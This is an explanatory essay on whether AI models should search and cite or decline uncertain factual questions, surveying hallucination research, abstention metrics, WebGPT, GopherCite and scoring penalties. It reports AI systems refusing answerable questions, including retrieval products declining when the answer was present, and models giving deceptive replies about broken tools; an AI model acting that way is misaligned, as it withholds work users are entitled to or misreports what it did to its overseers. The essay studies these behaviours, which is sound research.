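# Should AI models search and cite instead of declining to answer uncertain factual questions?

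## Declining, hedging and looking things up

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a huge body of text, and it retains, in some form, much of what that text records about the world. People often ask factual questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which run on these models. When a model has no good basis for an answer, it can guess, guess with a warning (hedging), decline to answer (abstention), or fetch documents (retrieval) and answer from them with citations (grounding). Answering from training alone is called "closed-book" answering. Models also refuse requests that look dangerous, but that is a separate subject.

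OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, that a model that lacks confidence should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. The rule lists these options without ranking them, and most of the argument is about which should come first and whether any of them can replace another.

### Why a model can be unsure

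Researchers measure how unsure a model is by the probability it assigns to its answer, or by how much its answers vary when they ask the same question several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

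Kalai's birthday is a rare fact, and rarity is one of the main reasons models get facts wrong. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe training text as steeply skewed, with most knowledge appearing infrequently. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured the effect by counting, for each quiz question, the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models of that time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on them. Retrieval reduced the dependence on training text.

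For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The reasoning is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. The minimum applies to a model whose probabilities match its training data, and later training can in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of making those errors.

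A fact can also be newer than the training text. The Model Spec's example is the population of Paraguay. A model that states the 2022 census count of 6,109,644 as the current figure breaks OpenAI's rule, because the number is probably out of date. In the approved reply, the model searches the web and reports an estimate of about 6.97 million for January 2025.

Sometimes the thing a question asks about does not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 names of non-existent things by recombining parts of real names (one is a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human") and removing any that appeared in a very large collection of text. They tested six fairly small open models on the full set. The models treated the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant, which assumes that it exists.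 Search can supply a rare or recent fact, but there is nothing to find about an invented thing, and an empty results page looks much the same when the thing is real but obscure.

### One question, four policies

The question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation?" can be answered from the dissertation's title page. Kalai submitted *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in May 2001.

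*Answering from memory.* In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of a dissertation, and none of them searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek named a thesis on algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama named one on learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. These false titles were believable, and a user could not have told them from a true one just by reading them. Answering from memory works well for famous facts, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation, which models seldom get wrong.

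*Hedging.* The model answers, "I think it was 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning', but I'm not certain." The title is still wrong, but the user now has a reason to check it. OpenAI's rules reserve "I think" and "it might be" for cases where the model has a leading guess, and "I don't know" for cases where it has none. Hedging fails when the model is as likely to hedge right answers as wrong ones. A user who discards every hedged answer then loses correct ones, and a user who has seen too many hedges stops reading them.

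*Declining.* "I don't know the title of his dissertation" doesn't help the user, but it does no harm either. It is more useful if the model adds where to look, such as the university's list of technical reports. The user loses out when the model would have answered correctly. The Model Spec counts a bare "This question is too hard for me", in reply to a difficult mathematics problem, as a violation. Declining can also turn into premise denial, which is worse. "Kalai never wrote a dissertation" sounds cautious, but it is a factual claim made without evidence, not an admission of ignorance.

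*Searching and citing.* If the search goes well, the model finds the title page, gives the right title and links to it, and the user can confirm the answer in a few seconds. No other policy does as well on this question. But a page on Microsoft's website lists the same technical report as Kalai's *Better Computers for Better People* (2001), with the same report number (CMU-CS-01-132) and the same opening to the abstract. A model that finds that page first will report a title that is not on the thesis and link to a reputable site that supports it, so a user who checks the link will become more confident in the wrong answer.

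OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. But a model has to choose how to respond before anyone knows whether its answer is right, so answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above a cut-off, the answering threshold. This threshold is higher when a wrong answer does more harm compared with no answer.

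### How retrieval works, and where it goes wrong

Google's instructions for developers show the sequence at work on the question of who won the Euro 2024 football championship. Most systems follow roughly these steps:

1. The model judges whether a search would help and, if so, writes one or more queries. Here the query is "UEFA Euro 2024 winner".
2. A search engine returns pages or passages, ranked by how well they match the query.
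3. The system puts the top results into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. There is a limit to how much goes in. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used the top five passages for one of their question sets and cut the text at 6,000 tokens (word fragments).
4. The model writes an answer, drawing on the passages and on whatever it retains from training.
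5. The system ties stretches of the answer to sources. In the example, the sentence that Spain beat England 2–1 links to Al Jazeera, and the next one, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA.

A search agent is a model that runs this loop by itself, reading the results and deciding whether to search again or answer. Searching takes time and costs money. Google charges developers $14 per thousand searches beyond a free monthly allowance.

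Errors can occur at several points. The model may never run a search, or the results may not contain the answer. Joren and colleagues had a language model judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a definite answer, which they call sufficient context. In Musique, a dataset whose questions each require combining several facts, the model judged the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Musique is hard by design, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday searches, but it shows that text on the right topic can easily lack the answer.

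A source can be wrong, as the Microsoft listing is. Requiring sufficient context doesn't protect against this, because text can meet the definition even if its answer is incorrect. The definition allows this deliberately, since a system in use doesn't have the correct answer to compare the text with.

A model can also misread a good source. Joren and colleagues found that models still answered a fair number of questions incorrectly when the passages contained all the necessary information, and they conclude that better retrieval alone will not solve the problem. Some of these failures came from combining facts incorrectly. In their example, a page stating that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born, but a model might write that he was born there too.

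Finally, the citation may not match the claim. A model might read both the thesis and the Microsoft listing and give the correct title, but link to the listing.

That last case is a true statement with a bad citation, and the Microsoft title is a false statement with a good one. Whether a claim is true and whether the cited page backs it (its citation support) are separate questions. The dissertation gives an example of every combination:

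| | The cited page says so | The cited page does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning", with a link to Kalai's title page | "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning", with a link to the Microsoft listing of Kalai's thesis |
| False | "Better Computers for Better People", with a link to the Microsoft listing of Kalai's thesis | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with a link to Kalai's title page |

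Someone who clicks the link will notice a problem with both answers in the right-hand column, including the true one, but not with the false answer at the bottom left. A study that measures only citation support would count that false answer as a success, so support rates and accuracy rates are not interchangeable.

### Keeping score

Comparing a system that declines with one that searches takes more than a count of right answers. Researchers mostly use three quantities.

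- Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers at all.
- Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.
- Over-abstention is declining a question that the system could have answered correctly. As a rate, it is the number of such questions divided by all those that the system would get right if it had to answer everything.

In an invented example, three systems get the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them from memory and gets 60 right. The second is the same model with instructions to decline when unsure, and the questions it declines include 15 it would have answered correctly. The third searches and wrongly declines two.

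| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Memory, declines when unsure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 90% | 25% (15 of 60) |
| Searches and cites | 80 | 15 | 5 | 95% | 84% | 2% (2 of 82) |

Caution lifts the model's selective accuracy from 60% to 90% but halves its coverage. The searching system gives far more right answers than the cautious one, but also three times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the table doesn't show.

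Definitions of over-abstention vary. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, whether or not the model would have got them right. If all 100 questions have answers, the cautious system scores 50% by that definition instead of 25%, because the measure also penalizes it for abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

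OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows this trade-off in two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined one. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. Its coverage was therefore 48%, against 99% for o4-mini, and its selective accuracy was about 46%, against 24%. A leaderboard that ranks by right answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Over-abstention can't be calculated from these figures because nobody made the newer model answer the 52 questions it declined.

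Selective accuracy alone can mislead just as badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is more reliable. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of errors per question asked, though the model gets no better at choosing which questions to answer. They therefore propose comparing systems at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey of the field, also lists the reverse measure, which fixes a minimum accuracy and counts how many questions a system can answer while staying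 above it.

Improving a model in one respect does not necessarily improve it in others. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so some of their apparent good judgement was a general tendency to decline. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that methods that add step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining.

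### What the dispute is about

People disagree about what a model with a search engine should do when it can't answer reliably from memory. One position is that it should search and cite instead of declining, because the answer can usually be found. A second is that "I don't know" should remain an ordinary reply even for a model that can search, because searches fail and, as Kalai and colleagues point out, tests that give no credit for abstaining also reward guessing after a failed search. A third is that the model should answer only what the retrieved sources support and decline the rest, even where its memory might have been enough.

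## The case for searching and citing instead of declining

A refusal leaves the user no better informed and may send them to a worse source. Most of the facts that models are unsure of are probably online somewhere, as the title of Kalai's dissertation is. A model that finds the page can answer and link to it, while a model that only hedges tells the user to check without showing where.

In practice, the main proponents of this argument want a model to search first and decline if that doesn't work. None of them goes as far as the argument would if taken literally, which is that a model with a search engine never needs to say "I don't know". Two early systems that put the idea into practice, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, both had a way of not answering, and OpenAI still trains its models to admit when a search has failed.

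### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads the question and part of a web page, then issues a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling down or saving a passage as a reference. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from its saved references. The researchers first trained it to imitate people, using about 6,000 examples of them answering questions with the same browser. They then trained a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest.

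The researchers required references to help graders as much as users. Deciding whether a claim is true can take expertise and a long search, and graders often disagree. It is much easier to judge whether a quoted passage supports the claim, so references gave the researchers better ratings to train on, and users can check answers the same way.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is a more relevant test here. With one of the two prompts tested, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always answered. Although the scoring counts "I have no comment" as truthful, WebGPT was still truthful more often than GPT-3 (75% of the time), and its answers were both true and informative 54% of the time. The comparison is slightly inexact because people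 graded WebGPT's answers and an automated metric graded GPT-3's.

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 declined to comment with one prompt and predicted seven years of bad luck with the other. WebGPT warned that you might cut yourself. But when the researchers asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". It sometimes quoted very unreliable websites. It also had a command to end the session without answering if a question was nonsensical or controversial.

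### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, started from the problem that "users can't trust any given claim a model makes without fact-checking". A link to a whole page still leaves the reader with a lot of work, so their system, GopherCite, gives a short answer together with a word-for-word quotation. It works like this:

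1. The system passes the user's question, unchanged, to Google Search and takes the top pages.
2. A language model with 280 billion parameters reads the pages one at a time and writes several candidate answers, each with a quotation. A constraint on its output makes the quotation match the page exactly.
3. A second model, trained on about 33,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, scores the candidates.
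4. The system shows the candidate with the highest score. If even that score is below a threshold, it replies "I don't know".

The developers can move the threshold to make the system more or less cautious. Menick and colleagues called this way of abstaining "a core contribution of our work" when they announced the system in *GopherCite* (2022).

Human raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation supported it. When GopherCite had to answer everything, 80% of its answers to questions that people had typed into Google were good, as were 67% of its answers to "explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, those figures rose to just over 90% and 80%. For every 100 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

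| Questions | Policy | Good answers | Poor answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Google | Declines 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Reddit | Answers everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Reddit | Declines 30% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On the Google questions, declining removed 13 poor answers but also 17 good ones, so more than half of the refusals were unnecessary. On the harder Reddit questions, it removed 19 poor answers and 11 good ones. The exact split is uncertain because the test sets were small (115 and 121 questions), and the scores for answering everything had a margin of error of six or seven points. Both sides of the dispute can use this result, because abstention made a searching system much more reliable but also discarded many good answers.

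GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a system that must quote a source is at a disadvantage on such questions, because there may be no page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. The underlying model, without search, gave truthful answers more often than GopherCite (31% against 22%), partly because it more often gave uninformative ones.

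Search raised truthfulness in WebGPT but not in GopherCite. One likely reason is the choice of sources. Nakano and colleagues told their graders to favour trustworthy references, and they credit that instruction and Bing's filtering for WebGPT's gains. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned.

### Accuracy with and without search

Both systems are old and used weak models. The best current evidence comes from running the same model with and without search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with runs from August 2026) did this for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One set of 783 questions covered facts from before May 2024, which the models could in principle have learned in training. Another set of 288 covered things that had changed since their training, such as who now holds an office. Each model decided for itself whether to search, up to twice per question. For the second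 set, Kale also tried a simpler setup in which a program always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Recent facts, with search | Recent facts, given Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
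| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Search helped every model on the older facts, and it helped the smaller models most. GPT-5-mini with search beat the full GPT-5 without it. Search corrected far more answers than it spoiled. When Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, 295 wrong answers became right and 33 right answers became wrong, and each search cost one cent.

The last two columns bear on the claim that most uncertain questions have a documented answer. When the models ran their own searches, they missed roughly 30–40% of the recent facts. When they were given two Google results, they missed only 9–15%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how the models searched, and Kale attributes most of the errors to badly worded queries and poor sources. But Kale chose questions whose answers a couple of ordinary searches should turn up, so the results show how well search works when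 an answer is easy to find, but not how often uncertain questions have such an answer.

The same goes for SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gets 95.1% right with web search. That is about the highest score possible, since an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. On questions like these, a model that can search has almost no reason to decline.

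Search reduces errors less in strong models' longer answers. OpenAI asked its models for biographies and for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts, and had another model check each factual claim on the web. Two charts published with the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show that search cut the share of false claims in the biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% for the older o3 model and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model was more accurate from memory than the older one was with search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts than the previous default model in ChatGPT, but doesn't separate out the effect of search.

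Fan and colleagues wanted a test that models could not pass so easily by searching. They held three-turn conversations with models about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a claim failed if the source was wrong or did not contain what the model attributed to it. For programming, they counted whole replies that used software packages or functions that don't exist. Averaged over the four fields, search cut the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. However, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on legal questions, and so did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Outside programming, these figures measure whether the citations supported the claims, so some of the failed claims may have been true. Claude Opus 4.5 did cite real sources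 more often with search. On research questions, the share of its claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%.

In some fields search hardly helps. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of questions about pancreatic cancer, found no statistically significant gain from search for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search on, models sometimes left out correct material that they had included without it. One accurately described the phases of clinical trials from memory but omitted them when it could search. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave web results to five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that were checking text for false claims. The models caught more errors and gave fewer uncertain replies, but stronger models gained only a little.

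The evidence that search raises accuracy is strong for short questions with a findable answer, especially when the model is small or the fact is obscure or recent. It is weaker for expert questions that need a long answer.

### When the model doesn't search

An assistant that can search doesn't always do so. In Kale's tests, the models answered between 6% and 12.5% of the questions about recent facts without searching, and all of those answers were wrong.

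Chatbots failed in the same way in January 2026, when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked several of them about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which is built around web search, replied that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting". Wired called such answers expected behaviour, since the version of ChatGPT it used had no training data from after September 2024.

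The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames how ChatGPT decides when to search. Companies use automated systems to judge which questions justify the time and cost of a search, and they don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

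The Tow Center makes one of the firmest recent cases for searching. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT chooses when to search based on what the user asks, Perplexity promises content from the web "in real time", and Anthropic says much the same of Claude's search tool. CJR calls it "a product defect" when a company sells that feature and it doesn't run on a plain question about the news. Users can't be expected to guess which questions the system will treat as unimportant.

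This case covers one news event and a handful of queries, so it doesn't show how often assistants fail in this way, but it is a good example of premise denial. Answering "I have no information after September 2024" would have been honest and spared users a falsehood, but an assistant that searched would have told them what had happened.

### What declining costs

Refusals are useful only if the model declines the right questions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested how well models do this in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* by asking them to answer questions and say whether they were certain. On real Google queries, GPT-4 said it was uncertain 18.9% of the time, and about a quarter of those answers were right. It would have lost about 9% of its correct answers by declining those questions.

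That is a small loss, but declining when uncertain would have prevented only 28% of GPT-4's errors. The model got about half of the questions wrong and was certain of most of its wrong answers. When the researchers pushed ChatGPT to be more cautious by challenging its answers, it became uncertain about 89% of the questions, including 96% of those it had answered correctly. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may be better at judging their own answers.

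Ni and colleagues propose that a model answer from memory when it is certain and from retrieved documents when it is uncertain. With prompts that made the models less overconfident, this did about as well as searching for every question, or better, with far fewer searches. The method comes close to simply replacing declining with searching. It saves the correct answers that a refusal would have lost, but it doesn't prevent errors the model is certain of, such as ChatGPT's denial that Maduro had been captured.

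There is much less evidence about how users respond. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, which announces a ChatGPT update, cites user feedback and promises fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. The announcement is a company's summary of complaints, some of which were about safety refusals. It suggests that refusals and disclaimers annoy people but doesn't establish what they do next, so the claim that a refusal sends people to a worse source remains a plausible guess.

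### Is a more convenient answer a better one?

Users may prefer an answer with links to a refusal even when the answer is wrong, an objection Nakano and colleagues raised themselves. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations also made it look more authoritative, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. They called references "far from a panacea" and warned that training on graders' approval rewards a model for picking references that look convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

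In most of the tests above, search made answers more accurate as well as better liked, which is a good reply to part of this criticism. Citations also expose some errors, but only to people who open the links.

The reply is weaker against a model that declines well. If GPT-5 could decline exactly those of Kale's 783 older questions that it would get wrong from memory, it would give about 591 right answers and no wrong ones. With search it gave about 710 right answers and 73 wrong ones, or roughly 1.6 extra right answers for each wrong one. Most people would accept that trade for trivia but not for the dose of a drug. No real model declines so precisely, which favours searching, but a model can also search first and then decline if the results are poor. GopherCite did this, and OpenAI trains for something similar. OpenAI disabled gpt-5-thinking's browsing tool or made it return errors, and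 rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. In tests with broken tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive replies 11% of the time, against 61% for o3.

Declining after a search requires the model to recognize when its answer is still doubtful, and search seems to make that harder. Kale asked the models how confident they were in each answer and found that search made them more accurate but also overconfident. With search, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 10 percentage points to 17 for GPT-5, and from 8 to 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

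## The case for keeping "I don't know" even when a model can search

A model that searches before it answers still has to decide what to do when the results are sparse, outdated or contradictory. Kalai and colleagues argue that search makes such cases less common but will never eliminate them, so a model needs "I don't know" as a possible reply and some incentive to use it. They mostly criticize the tests that developers use to compare models.

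### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. When asked for Kalai's birthday, a model that replies "I don't know" always gets zero, while a model that picks a date at random gets the point about one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever a model believes about the correct answer, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

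The proof holds whether the model's beliefs come from training or from web pages, so Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models with retrieval, under the heading "Search (and reasoning) are not panaceas".

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and search settles 900 of them. On the other 100, its best guess is right one time in ten. Guessing would give it 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Declining would leave it with 900 right and none wrong, but it would rank lower if the test counts only right answers. With a better search engine that settles 990 questions, guessing on the last ten still gains a point and adds nine errors.

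The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but real models don't always behave that way. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, although it earned no accuracy points for doing so. The claim that accuracy scores put developers off methods that make models more honest needs evidence. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested one simple method on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. The table shows points per 100 questions.

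| Model | Right | Right, with the check | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 30 fewer wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the number of right answers would reject the check for all four models. The experiment doesn't show that any company has rejected a method for this reason. The low scores suggest that the models were answering from memory, since GPT-5 gets about 95% of these questions right when it can search.

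### The answering threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, which is to take off marks for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, declining earn 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

Answering pays only if this is above zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + λ) > λ, so the model should answer only if

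*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess, as under ordinary grading. The table gives the threshold for larger penalties and applies each penalty to the three invented systems from the section on scoring. The first system got 60 questions right and 40 wrong, the second got 45 right and 5 wrong, and the third got 80 right and 15 wrong.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Memory, always answers | Memory, declines when unsure | Searches and cites |
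|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 65 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 | 35 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 | −55 |

The searching system scores higher than the cautious one until λ reaches 3.5. At λ = 9, it would score higher by declining every question, and higher still by searching and answering only when it is at least 90% sure of what it found. The threshold applies to the model's confidence after the search, so this position doesn't require a model to decline before searching.

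(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% target. Its own formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

The right value of λ depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Since a grader can't know the harm in every case, they suggest stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. When they tried this, the four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

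Stating the rules also showed that ordinary grading can underestimate how many questions a model can answer. On SimpleQA with no stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When told to guess whenever unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was slightly more accurate when it guessed, but it had scored lower without a rule because it declined 63% of the questions.

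Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, and that the scheme does not account for hedged answers. A developer can also build the penalty into training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty fixes the threshold, and changing the threshold generally requires retraining.

### Should a citation raise the threshold?

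A wrong answer does harm only if somebody believes it. If a link makes a wrong answer more convincing, λ rises, and the threshold should rise too. For example, if citations tripled the harm of errors, λ would rise from 3 to 9, and the model would need to be 90% sure to give a cited answer, compared with 75% for an uncited one.

As it stands, this argument overlooks the fact that links make right answers more convincing too. A right answer that the reader ignores is worth nothing. If citations raise belief in right and wrong answers by the same proportion, the expected gain and the expected loss grow together and the threshold doesn't move. Suppose readers accept a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones. The expected value of answering is then *pr* − λ(1 − *p*)*w*, and answering pays if

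*p* > λ*w*/(*r* + λ*w*).

So the threshold depends on how well readers tell wrong answers from right ones. Here are some invented figures, with λ = 3:

| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Citations that readers take on trust | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Citations that readers open and check | 90% | 30% | 50% |

The argument therefore holds only if citations make readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That could happen if people treat a link as a sign of quality and don't open it, as Nakano and colleagues feared with WebGPT. It could also happen if the linked page supports the wrong answer, as Microsoft's listing of Kalai's thesis does. If readers do check, and most bad citations are easy to spot, a model that cites can reasonably answer at lower confidence than one that doesn't. Even where citations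 raise the confidence threshold for answering, search usually raises *p* too, so the model may still decline less often than it would without search.

### Questions with no answer to find

Some questions can't be answered by searching. Nobody may have published the birthday a user asks for, the event may not have happened yet, or the question may assume something false, such as the existence of a conference that Jung and Gonen invented. Other questions lack information that only the user has. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that a substantial part of the research on abstention concerns questions like these, where declining is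 the correct reply.

In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model and however well it searches. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and call hallucination inevitable. One of their arguments uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No method does this correctly for every program, so a model that always replies yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. But the theorem covers only models that have to reply yes or no. A model can always decline to answer, which is why Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable.

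Search can still help with unanswerable questions. It may turn up a page explaining that historians have never found Cleopatra's tomb, and a model that cites the page has given a proper answer. If the search finds nothing, the model is justified only in saying "I couldn't find anything about this", not in claiming that the question's premise is false.

Some questions have no findable answer, so some refusals will always be right, but they may not be common. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate what share of the questions people ask chatbots are of this kind. If the share is very small, this argument has little practical weight.

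### Does a high threshold waste what search found?

People who favour searching reply that a cautious model throws away good answers it has already found. GopherCite did so on Google questions, where its refusals removed more good answers than poor ones. Newer products do it too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems that answer from a customer's own documents. It used 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with one web document for each, and asked every question three times. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three systems.

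| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with documents | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, with documents | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai, with documents | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% |

Retrieval made far more difference than caution did. CustomGPT.ai's product gave about ten fewer right answers per 100 questions than Gemini's and only 0.7 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is at least about 15. In trial runs, a third of its failures were refusals to answer when the retrieved text contained the answer. OpenAI's product gave two fewer right answers per 100 than Gemini's and about one fewer wrong one, which is worthwhile once λ is around 2. The products run on different models, so caution isn't the only difference between them.

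For 18 of the questions, the collected document did not contain the answer. Gemini's product answered these 98.1% of the time, despite instructions to decline, while OpenAI's answered 22.2% of the time and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. Of the 53 answers that Gemini's product gave, 33 were right, presumably from memory. That is a success rate of 62%, against 97% on all the questions it answered. A 62% success rate justifies answering if λ = 1, but not if λ = 4, the value Do Rosario and colleagues used, which sets the threshold at 80%. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but guessing was much riskier on these questions, where retrieval had failed.

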